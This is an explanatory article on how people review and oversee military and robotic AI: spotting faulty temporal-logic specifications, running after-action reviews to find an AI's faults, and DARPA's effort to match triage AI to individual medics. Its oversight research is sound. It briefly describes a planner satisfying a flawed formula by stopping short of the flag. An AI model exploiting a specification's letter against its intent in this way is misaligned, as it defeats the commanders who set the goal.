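Suppose a robot moves around a grid one square at a time, never diagonally. It starts in column 1, row 5. An enemy stands still in column 5, row 5, and the flag is in column 9, row 5. The robot wins if it reaches the flag within 30 steps and never comes within one square of the enemy, diagonals included. It must therefore avoid the nine squares in columns 4 to 6 and rows 4 to 6.

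With x for the robot's column and y for its row, one specification is:

G[0,30](x ≤ 3 or x ≥ 7 or y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 7) and F[0,30](x = 9 and y = 5).

The first part requires the robot to stay away from the enemy at every step, and the second requires it to be on the flag's square at some step. The robot wins on any path that satisfies both parts, so the specification is valid. The shortest such path takes 12 steps: two down to row 3, eight across and two back up.

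An engineer might instead write the flag's column and row as separate goals:

G[0,30](x ≤ 3 or x ≥ 7 or y ≤ 3 or y ≥ 7) and F[0,30](x = 9) and F[0,30](y = 5).

The robot no longer has to be in column 9 and row 5 at the same time. It starts in row 5, so it meets the last condition before it moves. It can then go down to row 3, cross to column 9 and stop there, two squares from the flag. The robot then loses the game even though its path satisfies the whole formula.

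Someone who checks the second formula by imagining the robot walking to the flag will find that this path satisfies it too, and may well approve the formula. To find the fault, they have to look for a path that satisfies the formula but loses the game.

A specification can also be impossible to meet. If the engineer added "always stay in columns 1 to 8" to the first formula, no path could satisfy it, because the flag is in column 9.

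### Worse than approving everything

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell these kinds of specification apart. All three worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and the US Defense Department funded the study. They had reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

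The researchers recruited 62 adults from a pool of volunteers that included members of the general public and of research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers had lowered some people's self-ratings of familiarity because a few participants thought everyday arithmetic counted as formal logic.

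Participants first learned the rules of a capture-the-flag game and the notation, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who stood still. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that meets it wins.
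- It is invalid, because no plan can meet it.
- It is invalid, because a plan can meet it and still lose.

They also rated their confidence in each answer. They received $5 for taking part and 67 cents for each correct answer, with a $25 bonus for the best score.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would get 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have averaged about 50%, which is better than the average participant did. Luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of only about 9 points, so some people were much better at the task than others.

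The researchers showed the specifications as raw formulas, as English text with indented clauses, and as decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no conditions. People preferred the English, but the form made no significant difference to their accuracy. Neither did the length of the specification or how deeply its clauses were nested. However, Siu told MIT News (2023) that the specifications came to no more than a paragraph of text, much less than any real system would need.

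Participants usually judged a specification valid, even when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone using this method would always approve the faulty flag formula.

The people familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but the two groups' approval rates did not differ significantly. Those familiar with formal methods were also very confident whether they were right or wrong, while the rest were at least slightly more confident when they were right. Thirteen people are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a commander shouldn't take an expert's confidence as evidence that a formula is correct.

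### Proving the wrong thing

Suppose nobody notices the fault in the second flag formula, and an engineer gives it to a planning program that looks for the shortest path. The losing path takes 10 steps and the shortest winning path takes 12, so the program chooses the losing one. A model checker then correctly proves that the plan satisfies the formula, even though the plan leaves the robot two squares from the flag.

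This is a specification error, with no error in execution. Software could catch it only if somebody had also written a separate, correct definition of winning. Siu and colleagues had one, so they could mark the answers. A commander usually has no separate statement of the goal to check the first against.

The bias towards approving is easy to miss in practice. If 95% of an army's specifications are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and catches none of the faults.

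### Would trained soldiers do better?

The participants had only a short tutorial, and more training would probably help. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students on a university logic course and researchers who had already used linear temporal logic, a simpler relative without time windows. They asked both groups, who knew more than the participants here, to translate from English into the logic and back.

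| | English to formula, wrong | Formula to English, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57 students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The researchers did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of the formulas wrong. The most common mistake was leaving out an "always". Without it, a condition applies only to the first moment, so "stay out of the town" becomes "do not start in the town". Half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 in 2022 also misread "until", forgetting that the second condition has to come true.

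Greenman and colleagues chose some of these questions because they had tripped people up before, so the error rates are probably higher than in everyday work. They started the project after two of them heard a roboticist explain temporal logic incorrectly at a research talk, an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

Training in logic may be the wrong kind of training, because experts in formal methods mostly write rules and get little practice at looking for ways around them. Siu and colleagues suggest learning from auditors and lawyers, whose work involves finding where rules fail.

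Capture the flag is also a toy problem. The enemies never moved, the rules were short and everyone knew exactly what winning meant, all of which made the task easier than real validation. But real operators have some advantages, because they know how often their system's rules tend to be wrong and have more than 67 cents at stake. Siu and colleagues don't claim that their 45% figure would apply to a real robot.

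Siu and colleagues also don't report recruiting any soldiers. An officer who knows the terrain might quickly spot a plan that satisfies a formula but would fail. But familiarity can also mislead. In experiments from the 1990s that Siu and colleagues cite, computer scientists reasoned less logically about formal specifications that referred to real things, because they relied on what they knew about those things instead of what was written. An officer who knows that no sensible unit would stop two squares from its objective might not notice that the formula allows it. Nobody seems to have run the test with officers, though it would be cheap.

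### Making people draw the paths

The same laboratory tried to improve on the 45%. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) asked 55 people to judge ten specifications each for a robot as valid or invalid. To win, the robot had to reach an objective within 30 steps without coming within one square of an enemy. Two of the three groups had to support their answers by drawing paths for the robot. They had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won to approve it, or one that satisfied it and lost to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked that each path satisfied the specification.

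| | Correct answers | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but drawing took about twice as long. Average accuracy was 65%, about 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. In the first experiment, people beat guessing by 12 points.

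This time, accuracy didn't differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards approving didn't clearly reappear. Approving a specification took more drawing than rejecting one, which may have discouraged approval in two of the groups. Siu and colleagues did find signs of a similar bias when they reanalysed Greenman's data.

The drawings help to explain the mistakes. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification had often understood the rules and drawn winning paths that satisfied it, but missed the losing paths it also allowed. One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Looking for losing paths this way is a better check, and software could do some of it. Signal temporal logic can measure how narrowly a path satisfies a formula, so Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing people the paths that barely satisfy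 it.

Engineers already have tools of this kind. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a paper on safety in automated driving, describes STL Debugger, which shows users examples of what a formula means so they can compare them with what they intended. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas, even though they had a background in logic.

### Translating the formula back

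Another remedy is a back brief, in which software turns the formula back into English for the user to accept or correct. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, tested this with language models on 500 requirements for cars, drones, warehouse vehicles and smart homes. In one case, the user wanted a blind to stay closed for the next five minutes, but the model wrote "eventually closed" instead of "always closed". The software restated this as "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds", which exposed the mistake, and the model corrected it.

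The two strongest models got about 89% of the formulas right on the first attempt and 99% after corrections. Language models played the user in most of this testing, but Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with real people. People eventually accepted a formula in 72% of these sessions, and in 96% of those that used the four best models. Ye and Yin don't report how often the accepted formulas were right.

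A wrong approval ends the process. When Ye and Yin made the simulated user wrongly approve 10% of the time, one of the smaller models appeared to succeed in 92% of cases, while its true accuracy fell from 76% to 62.5%. The best models lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy because they rarely offered a wrong formula.

English restatements can help here, even though the English version didn't help Siu's participants, because Ye and Yin's users had an easier task. They had to decide whether a sentence matched what they meant, while Siu's participants had to work out every plan that a set of rules would allow. A restatement will reveal an "eventually" in place of an "always". It is less likely to reveal the error in the flag formula, because many people would accept the sentence "At some point the robot is in column 9, and at some point it is in row 5."

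### Other ways to write a mission

Some engineers avoid formulas. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) compared four alternatives and asked experts to rate their analysis. Behaviour trees specify which action a robot should try next and what it should do if that action fails, while state machines list the situations a robot can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Both are popular with roboticists, but neither handles tasks for people well. Hierarchical task networks, which break a mission into smaller tasks much as a staff does, and business process diagrams handle coordination better but are harder to build. Filippone and colleagues found no accepted standard.

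All four notations mostly describe how to do the mission. A temporal logic formula can instead state what must be true and leave the method open, as commanders prefer. A method may be easier to picture than a formula, but the comparison covers what each notation can express and which tools support it. It does not cover whether people can find a mistake in a mission written in any of these notations.

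People can also show what they want. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), researchers created example arrangements of objects from 12 formal rules, then compared participants' own arrangements with the specifications they wrote. Depending on the rule, 74% to 100% of people followed it in their arrangements, but only 0% to 86% included it in their formal specifications. Their ordinary-language descriptions also left out more than their arrangements did. An arrangement can follow a rule by accident, so the arrangement figures probably overstate how much people meant to convey.

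### Learning a rule from its failures

*CEDAR* (Chen, Velasquez and Trivedi, 2026) lets people correct a rule by giving an example of where it goes wrong. The DARPA-funded system controls a character in the video game Minecraft. It stores each rule as a finite automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that classifies every sequence of events as allowed or forbidden.

To learn "sleep at night", the system queries a language model about whether various sequences of events obey the instruction, and an algorithm builds an automaton from the answers. A person then looks for a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton wrongly allows or forbids. If there is one, the algorithm revises the automaton to fit it, and the person looks again. The system then combines this automaton with one for a skill, such as mining diamonds, so that the character can do only what both allow.

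The sleeping rule required eight counterexamples, "mine only at night" required five and "stay in the windswept forest" required four. In all five trials, the character found a diamond and obeyed the sleeping rule. Two other systems, in which a language model writes program code, never did both in the same trial, even with an added check for the rule. With only five trials, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

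One of the researchers supplied all the counterexamples, so it is unclear how well other people would do. Chen and colleagues warn that a wrong counterexample produces the wrong rule, and that the person and the language model may share a misunderstanding, which would then go uncorrected. If an automaton has the wrong meaning, combining it exactly with another does not fix the error.

A single counterexample, the path that ends in column 9, row 3, would be enough to show that the flag formula is faulty. The commander could see that this path fails without reading any logic, but would have to think of the path or see the robot take it.

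## Finding an AI's faults by reviewing its games

People more easily notice that a robot can stop short of the flag after they have watched it do so. Armies have long learned from soldiers in this way, by reviewing exercises afterward. In the mid-1970s the US Army made this a routine called the after-action review, and researchers at Oregon State University have since adapted it for judging AI.

An after-action review covers what was supposed to happen, what happened, what went right or wrong, and how the unit should do the task next time. The U.S. Army's *The Leader’s Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) gives the example of a squad that has just destroyed an enemy observation post. The squad leader lays out pinecones to represent the soldiers, and everyone goes through the fight from start to finish.

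The review compares what the unit did with what was supposed to happen, as set by the commander's intent and the training objectives. The guide warns leaders against simply delivering a critique, because soldiers remember more when they discover for themselves what went wrong. The U.S. Army published a newer guide in 2025 that also covers reviews in combat, according to its *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025).

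Reviewers have to work out an AI's reasons from its actions or from whatever explanation its software can produce, whereas a soldier can tell the squad why they turned left.

### A review for one person and a machine

People struggle to find an AI's faults in its games without a routine. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) had 20 players of the strategy game StarCraft II work in pairs to try to understand an AI player's decisions in a recorded match. The "AI" was really a human professional. The participants missed events that mattered to them. More than 70% of the questions they asked aloud were about what was happening, and only 10% were about why.

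Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”*, introduced after-action review for AI, or AAR/AI. The Army's review is a team discussion, but here one person judges the AI while a facilitator asks the questions:

1. The facilitator explains the situation and its rules.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen in the next few rounds.
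4. The reviewer watches those rounds and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer suggests why it happened, then studies the AI's explanation.
6. The reviewer says what they would change, and whether they would let the AI make such decisions for them.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 through the game, the reviewer considers what went well and badly overall.

The researchers built a game, Tug-of-War, inside StarCraft II. Two AI players each defend two bases, one in each lane. Every round, they can buy buildings that produce troops, which march down the lane and fight without further orders. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

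The AI under review chooses its purchases by looking two rounds ahead. It predicts what each side might buy and what the battlefield would then look like, and estimates its chance of winning from there. Its explanation is a diagram of part of this search.

Suppose the game pauses at round 8. The reviewer writes down what they expect the AI to buy and in which lane, watches the round, and then describes what it bought, why, and what it should have bought. Next they open the diagram. In one branch, the AI predicts that the enemy's bottom base will be badly damaged in round 9 and back at full health in round 10. Bases can't heal in this game, so the prediction must be wrong. The reviewer marks the spot and describes the fault.

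Someone who only watched the game would never see this fault, because the base heals only in the AI's predictions. The experts who watched playbacks of Lockheed Martin's simulated dogfights judged the flying itself. A diagram like this one lets a reviewer catch bad reasoning even when it produces a good move.

### Ten faults and two groups

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the routine helps. The researchers recruited 65 people who had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours but had never taken a class in AI. They assigned 33 to the AAR/AI group and 32 to a comparison group by coin flip. Everyone watched the same game, knew that the AI would lose, and had to find problems in the AI's decisions.

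The game paused for review at two points, and the diagrams at each contained five faults. Five of the ten faults were impossible predictions about the battlefield, like the healing base. The other five were bad estimates of who would win. In one, the AI gave itself a 99% chance of winning if it bought one marine and a 0.1% chance if it bought two.

Both groups saw the same diagrams. The comparison group said what the AI had just done and then searched the diagrams however they liked. The AAR/AI group also had to say why the AI had done it and what they would change, and its members answered similar questions about every problem they reported. Its members had to finish one row of a diagram before starting another, and could label each problem.

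| | With AAR/AI | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems reported per person | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that found a fault | 18% | 12% |

These percentages give half credit for locating a fault and half for describing it. The AAR/AI group did better on all ten faults. Khanna and colleagues say its members were almost six times as likely to find any given fault, but that figure is an odds ratio. Their share of faults found was about three times as high.

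This is a large improvement, but even with AAR/AI people missed more than three-quarters of the faults. Most of their reports were false alarms or repeats. However, about 70 of the group's 435 reports had labels such as "no problem", so the 18% is a little lower than it should be.

The faults were also easier to find than natural ones. People in pilot sessions had rarely spotted the originals, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. The one they left unchanged was the only fault that nobody in the comparison group found. The researchers also chose which rounds to review and trimmed the diagrams to the parts that contained faults, which a reviewer of a new system couldn't do. But sessions lasted only two hours, and people with more time would probably have found more faults.

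It is unclear which part of the routine helped. The AAR/AI group had extra questions, labels and a fixed order of work, and it also spent longer on the task, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time.

All ten faults were errors in how the AI pursued the right goal, which was to win the game. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would notice an AI competently pursuing the wrong goal. Step 3 ought to help them notice, because it asks the reviewer what *should* happen, but this experiment instead asked what the AI *would* do. A reviewer could correctly predict that an AI will shell a town without considering whether the commander wants the town shelled. The question about what to change gives the reviewer another chance to object.

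Researchers have since adapted the routine for newer AI. In *How Far Are We?* (2023), students used it to assess faults in ChatGPT's help with software engineering. ChatGPT doesn't choose its words by searching a tree of game positions, so reviewers have no equivalent diagram to inspect. They can ask it for reasons, but these may not describe how it produced the answer.

### When to hand over control

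Finding a fault is most useful if it helps the user decide when to stop relying on the AI. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) studied this decision in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. Like the Oregon State group, they had DARPA funding to make AI easier to explain. Their participants played a small StarCraft II game with an AI helper and chose when to give it control.

The researchers had deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the enemy waves. In certain situations, it stopped attacking and just moved towards the enemy. This happened, for example, when an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

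Participants played alone, then with the helper, then with it again after an interactive after-action review. In the review they could replay a game, select any of the helper's actions and see which conditions had led to it, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. Afterwards they understood the helper better, made better decisions about when to use it, and scored higher. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. Some participants learned to work around a fault by luring enemies out of the bottom left so that the helper would keep fighting.

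Planted faults suit this kind of review because each follows a fixed rule that an explanation can reveal. The team's earlier, more complicated game had gone badly because an hour wasn't long enough to explain everything its AI might do. Druce and colleagues suggest that a simpler, less capable AI may sometimes make a better partner than a stronger one that people can't predict.

Even in the simpler game, participants formed very wrong ideas about the helper. Some saw a few failures, decided that the "AI is terrible" and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. People also described the helper as "scared of the big enemies", or credited it with elaborate tactics when it was doing something simple, such as attacking the nearest enemy.

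Mai and colleagues saw a similar mistake in Tug-of-War. One participant thought the AI had followed "a whole game plan from the beginning", although it never looked more than two rounds ahead. An officer who believed this of a planning system might trust it to save reserves for a battle it had not considered.

Druce and colleagues had some success correcting these ideas. They asked participants to read explanations aloud and say what each one meant, and showed them starkly contrasting examples of the helper doing well and badly.

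### Blaming the wrong adviser

When several AI systems contribute to a result, a reviewer also has to work out which one to correct. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a naval game that 26 people played six times each. The player had five aircraft to defend a carrier and attack the enemy's over seven minutes. Every minute, DefenseAI recommended how many aircraft to send to defend and OffenseAI how many to send to attack, and the player made the final decision.

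An aircraft lasted at most two minutes after launch, so the timing of the defence mattered a lot. DefenseAI tended to recommend sending several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but players scored better when they waited and sent defenders gradually. OffenseAI tended to recommend attacking early, but the timing of the attack had less effect on the score.

After a bad game, a player would usually have gained most by overruling DefenseAI. Many players instead kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attacks, a change they made much less often after a good game. Players also tended to become more cautious overall after heavy losses, although the best defence involved taking more risk.

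Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. A player who lost had made up to seven pairs of decisions, each of which affected the next. The screen showed a running score, but the player couldn't tell from it which decisions had caused the loss.

Players may instead have correctly seen a problem with the defence but chosen a poor remedy. Both advisers drew on the same five aircraft, so delaying an attack kept more of them available to defend. The researchers asked players about each AI's mistakes but haven't analysed the answers, so the only evidence of what players blamed is what they did next. The best strategy here means only the one that scored highest in these games. Under either interpretation, players changed something that mattered less and often left the larger problem in place.

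A step-by-step review might help, because it would make the player judge each launch separately. Parakh and Feigh recommend displays that show how much each decision contributed to the result, though they didn't test one. A simulator could also replay a lost game with only the defence changed, and then with only the attack changed. If only the change in defence turned the loss into a win, the player would know which adviser to overrule.

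### What the games leave out

A review can find only faults that appear in the games under review. Suppose a fault occurs in one game in a hundred, and a reviewer studies 20 games chosen at random. The chance that the fault appears in at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

Raising that chance to 95% would require reviewing 299 games. Participants in Mai's study spent about 50 minutes reviewing one game, even though they stopped only about every third round. At that rate, reviewing that many would take about 250 hours, and the reviewer could still overlook the fault when it appeared.

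An AI can also look competent in every ordinary game and fail as soon as something changes. Druce and colleagues trained one to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. It played about as well as a human, and it would approach an enemy and then turn onto a side street at the last moment, as if it understood the danger.

But the team's software couldn't sensibly explain these moves. After a lot of debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was in the AI. They removed some or all of the enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited, or moved the player somewhere else. The AI's score fell sharply every time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorized good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule for new ones. Reviewing more recordings of ordinary games would have made the AI look more reliable.

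Deliberately changing the situation is therefore a better way to look for rare failures than reviewing more games at random, although someone has to think of the right changes. Training on varied situations also helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. In another game, an AI trained on 10,000 variations still failed on about 10% of new ones.

Real operations are even harder to review, because reviews usually start with an incident that somebody noticed. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), which proposes a similar review for hospitals, warns that near-misses are more likely to be reviewed when clinicians recognize that AI was involved. It adds that investigators may lack the logs, the prompts or even the version of the model. Similarly, the Patriot battalion that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003 reportedly had no working data recorders.

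## DARPA's In the Moment: matching an AI to a particular medic's priorities

A reviewer can call an AI's move a mistake only if people broadly agree on what it should have done. In battlefield triage, deciding which casualties to treat first, experts often disagree. One medic will treat the most badly wounded soldier, while another will leave that soldier and use the time to save two others, and both can defend their choice. A goal such as "give the wounded the best care" is therefore incomplete until somebody specifies whose priorities apply.

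In 2022, DARPA announced a program called In the Moment to build and test AI for such decisions. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) explains that the usual tests of AI need an agreed right answer. Matt Turek, the program's manager, ruled out giving the AI one fixed attitude to risk, because commander's intent changes between scenarios.

Turek borrowed a solution from medical imaging. Radiologists disagree about exactly where an organ ends, so researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. In the Moment would similarly check whether an AI's decisions fall within the range of decisions that trusted medics make.

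The program's later experiments matched an AI to one particular person instead. DARPA hypothesizes that this makes the person more willing to let the AI take difficult decisions (*Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defines trust as this willingness to delegate. Matching an individual is a looser standard than the radiologists', because the AI can be as unusual as the medic it copies.

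### Measuring a medic

The program's main evaluation, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe, used four attributes.

| Attribute | What it measures | A medic who scores high might |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merit focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation | Treat the victim of an attack before the attacker |
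| Affiliation focus | How far the medic ranks patients by their closeness to the medic's own unit | Treat a comrade before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How far the medic puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous | Wait for the shooting to stop |
| Search or stay | How far the medic looks for more casualties instead of treating those already found | Leave a patient to search the next building |

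Researchers measure an attribute with probes, short scenarios that force a choice. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two casualties and five courses of action. The paper uses two other attributes: the priority a medic gives to saving the most lives and the priority a medic gives to patients' later quality of life.

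Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study and six per scenario in the next. With only six probes, a medic who would favour comrades in 80% of such choices has about a 10% chance of favouring them in three or fewer, and so appearing to have no preference for them.

To get more out of a few answers, the team used kernel density estimation, which places a small hump over each answer and adds the humps into a smooth curve. The curve shows which answers a person tends to give and how much they vary, but it can't replace the information more probes would have provided.

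The team then compared the person's curve with the AI's using a measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q, with M as their average, it is

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose there are only two choices, and a medic treats the comrade first 80% of the time. An AI that does so 70% of the time has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, and one that does so 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.28. A lower divergence gives a higher alignment score.

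This comparison measures how often someone makes a choice, but not in which situations. A medic might favour comrades except when a stranger is dying. An AI could favour comrades equally often, but mainly when a stranger is dying, and still get a nearly perfect score. Cohn and colleagues later developed a method that compares each answer with those a larger group gave to the same probe, which should catch some of these mismatches. McVay and colleagues describe their score only as the relationship between a person's decisions in the assessment and the AI's decisions.

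### Steering a language model

To find out whether a language model could take on someone's priorities, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes:

- **Protocol focus:** following the rules without making exceptions.
- **Fairness:** treating people alike whatever their identity, group or past actions.
- **Risk aversion:** preferring a more certain outcome, even if it is somewhat worse on average.
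- **Continuing care:** staying with current patients instead of switching to new ones.
- **Moral desert:** favouring patients who have behaved well, much like the later merit focus.
- **Utilitarianism:** doing the most good for the whole group.

In one scenario, a car injures a thief and, less severely, a bystander who tried to stop the thief. Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025) used ALIGN, a tool for comparing ways of steering models, to give this scenario to Mistral 7B, a small language model. With no instructions about priorities, the model chose to treat the thief first, citing the severity of the injuries. With a prompt asking for high moral desert, it chose to treat the bystander first, citing the bystander's greater "moral merit".

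The prompt defines the attribute and describes how people who score high or low on it behave. The model's own tendencies can still outweigh the prompt, so Hu and colleagues ran each scenario five times with the prompt for the level they wanted and five times with the prompt for the opposite level. They then subtracted the second set of answers from the first.

Suppose that, with the high-desert prompt, the model chooses to treat the thief first in three responses and the bystander first in two. With the low-desert prompt, it chooses the thief in all five. A majority vote on the high-desert responses alone would choose the thief. Subtracting the low-desert counts from the high-desert counts gives the thief 3 − 5 = −2 and the bystander 2 − 0 = 2, so the system chooses the bystander.

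The subtraction shows which option the prompt made more likely. It also cancels the effect of whatever made the model favour the thief under both prompts, which here was a good medical reason.

The method worked well on most of the models, all of which are now several generations old. The scores below combine accuracy at matching high and low targets, and a perfect score is 100.

| Model | No target | Prompt | Prompt and subtraction |
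| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

These scenarios were fairly easy, because the researchers designed them so that anyone who knew the definitions could tell the high answer from the low one. There were also few of them, with only three for protocol focus. When Ravichandran and colleagues tried newer models with the prompt alone, a model with 70 billion parameters matched the targets 74% of the time and one with 7 billion did so 75%.

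### Letting a formula choose

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, took the final choice away from the model. Their model scores every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute and writes out its reasons. A formula then picks the option whose scores are closest to the person's target profile:

distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + (s₂ − t₂)² + …],

where s is the option's score on an attribute and t is the target. The company Kitware, which employs the researchers, used this approach in the program, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*.

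Suppose the thief belongs to the medic's own unit and the bystander doesn't. Medic A has a target of 0.8 for merit and 0.3 for affiliation, while Medic B has 0.3 and 0.9. With invented scores for the two options, the distances are:

| | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance from Medic A | Distance from Medic B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treat the bystander first | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.14** | 0.92 |
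| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | **0.20** |

Medic A's AI treats the bystander first, and Medic B's treats the thief. As with a weighted sum, an officer who disagrees can look up the numbers and dispute them. The officer might also notice that the calculation doesn't include the severity of the injuries. Medic B's AI treats the more badly hurt patient first, but only because that patient is a comrade.

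The formula can also turn a mild tendency into a fixed rule. Suppose the profile contains only merit. A medic who favours the more deserving patient in 60% of cases then gets a target of 0.6. Because 0.6 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, the AI would treat the bystander first in every case like this one. Adams and colleagues designed the system so that developers can replace the distance formula, and a replacement could account for how much a person's answers vary.

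### Sixty-four military medics

Cohn and colleagues ran the first proper test of whether people trust an AI more when its priorities match their own. How closely an AI matched a participant didn't significantly predict how much that participant trusted it, for either attribute tested. The 32 participants included military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics.

The team then shortened the scenarios, added an injury severity score for each patient, and showed participants the options the AI had rejected. In the next study, alignment predicted trust for the attribute about saving the most lives but not for the one about quality of life. When the team changed how they measured the attributes and reanalysed the same data, alignment predicted trust for both.

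Cohn and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the failure, but changing the scoring after a weak result makes it easier to find an effect by chance. The evaluation by McVay and colleagues is a more useful test because it used different attributes.

The researchers recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. After each participant answered probes, the researchers selected the AI profiles that matched that participant most and least closely. Participants saw decisions made by AIs with these profiles and by a baseline AI with no target profile, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

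The correlation between alignment and trust was r = 0.22 when the AI matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when it matched them on several. Both results were statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other:

0.22² ≈ 0.05.

Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The other 95% could reflect how generous people are with their ratings, how sensible the decisions looked, or chance. With a correlation of this size, if alignment and trust both follow a bell curve, the better-matched AI in a random pair of ratings will have the higher trust rating about 57% of the time.

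The evaluation also made participants choose which of two AIs they would delegate to. They chose the matched AI over the baseline 85% of the time. According to Kitware, the goal of the program's second phase is to raise this preference from 60% to 85%.

Two things could explain why the correlation is so weak when the preference is so strong. First, like the Risk players who rated their goals, medics may use the same scale differently. This doesn't affect a forced choice, because the same person compares both AIs. Second, a forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one, so if nearly everyone liked the matched AI slightly better, it would win nearly every time.

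Someone who wanted to delegate to neither AI still had to pick one, so the 85% doesn't mean that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions.

McVay and colleagues also tested whether the attributes measured by the probes predict behavior elsewhere, by putting participants in a virtual-reality triage scene where they could act more freely. The attributes predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated and how they responded to threats, among other things. The researchers don't report how strong these effects were, but any successful prediction suggests that the profiles capture part of how medics behave.

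### The British trials

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and "quantity of life" as the factors under study. The researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. They showed each participant decisions by a "lead medic" who did or didn't share the participant's priorities, and asked whether the participant would delegate to that medic. Participants learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI.

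Dstl's account of March 2026 gives no results. It says the analysis will feed into further research on how people and AI work together.

DARPA planned from the start to hide the AI from participants, which keeps their general feelings about AI from influencing the results. But a medic in the field would know that an AI was involved. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of military ethical decisions, people who got advice from a robot often refused to trust its moral reasoning even when they agreed with it. The blinded experiments show that people prefer a decision-maker who decides as they do, but matching an AI to its user may help less than these experiments suggest once the user knows it is an AI.

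### Would it be wise to trust it?

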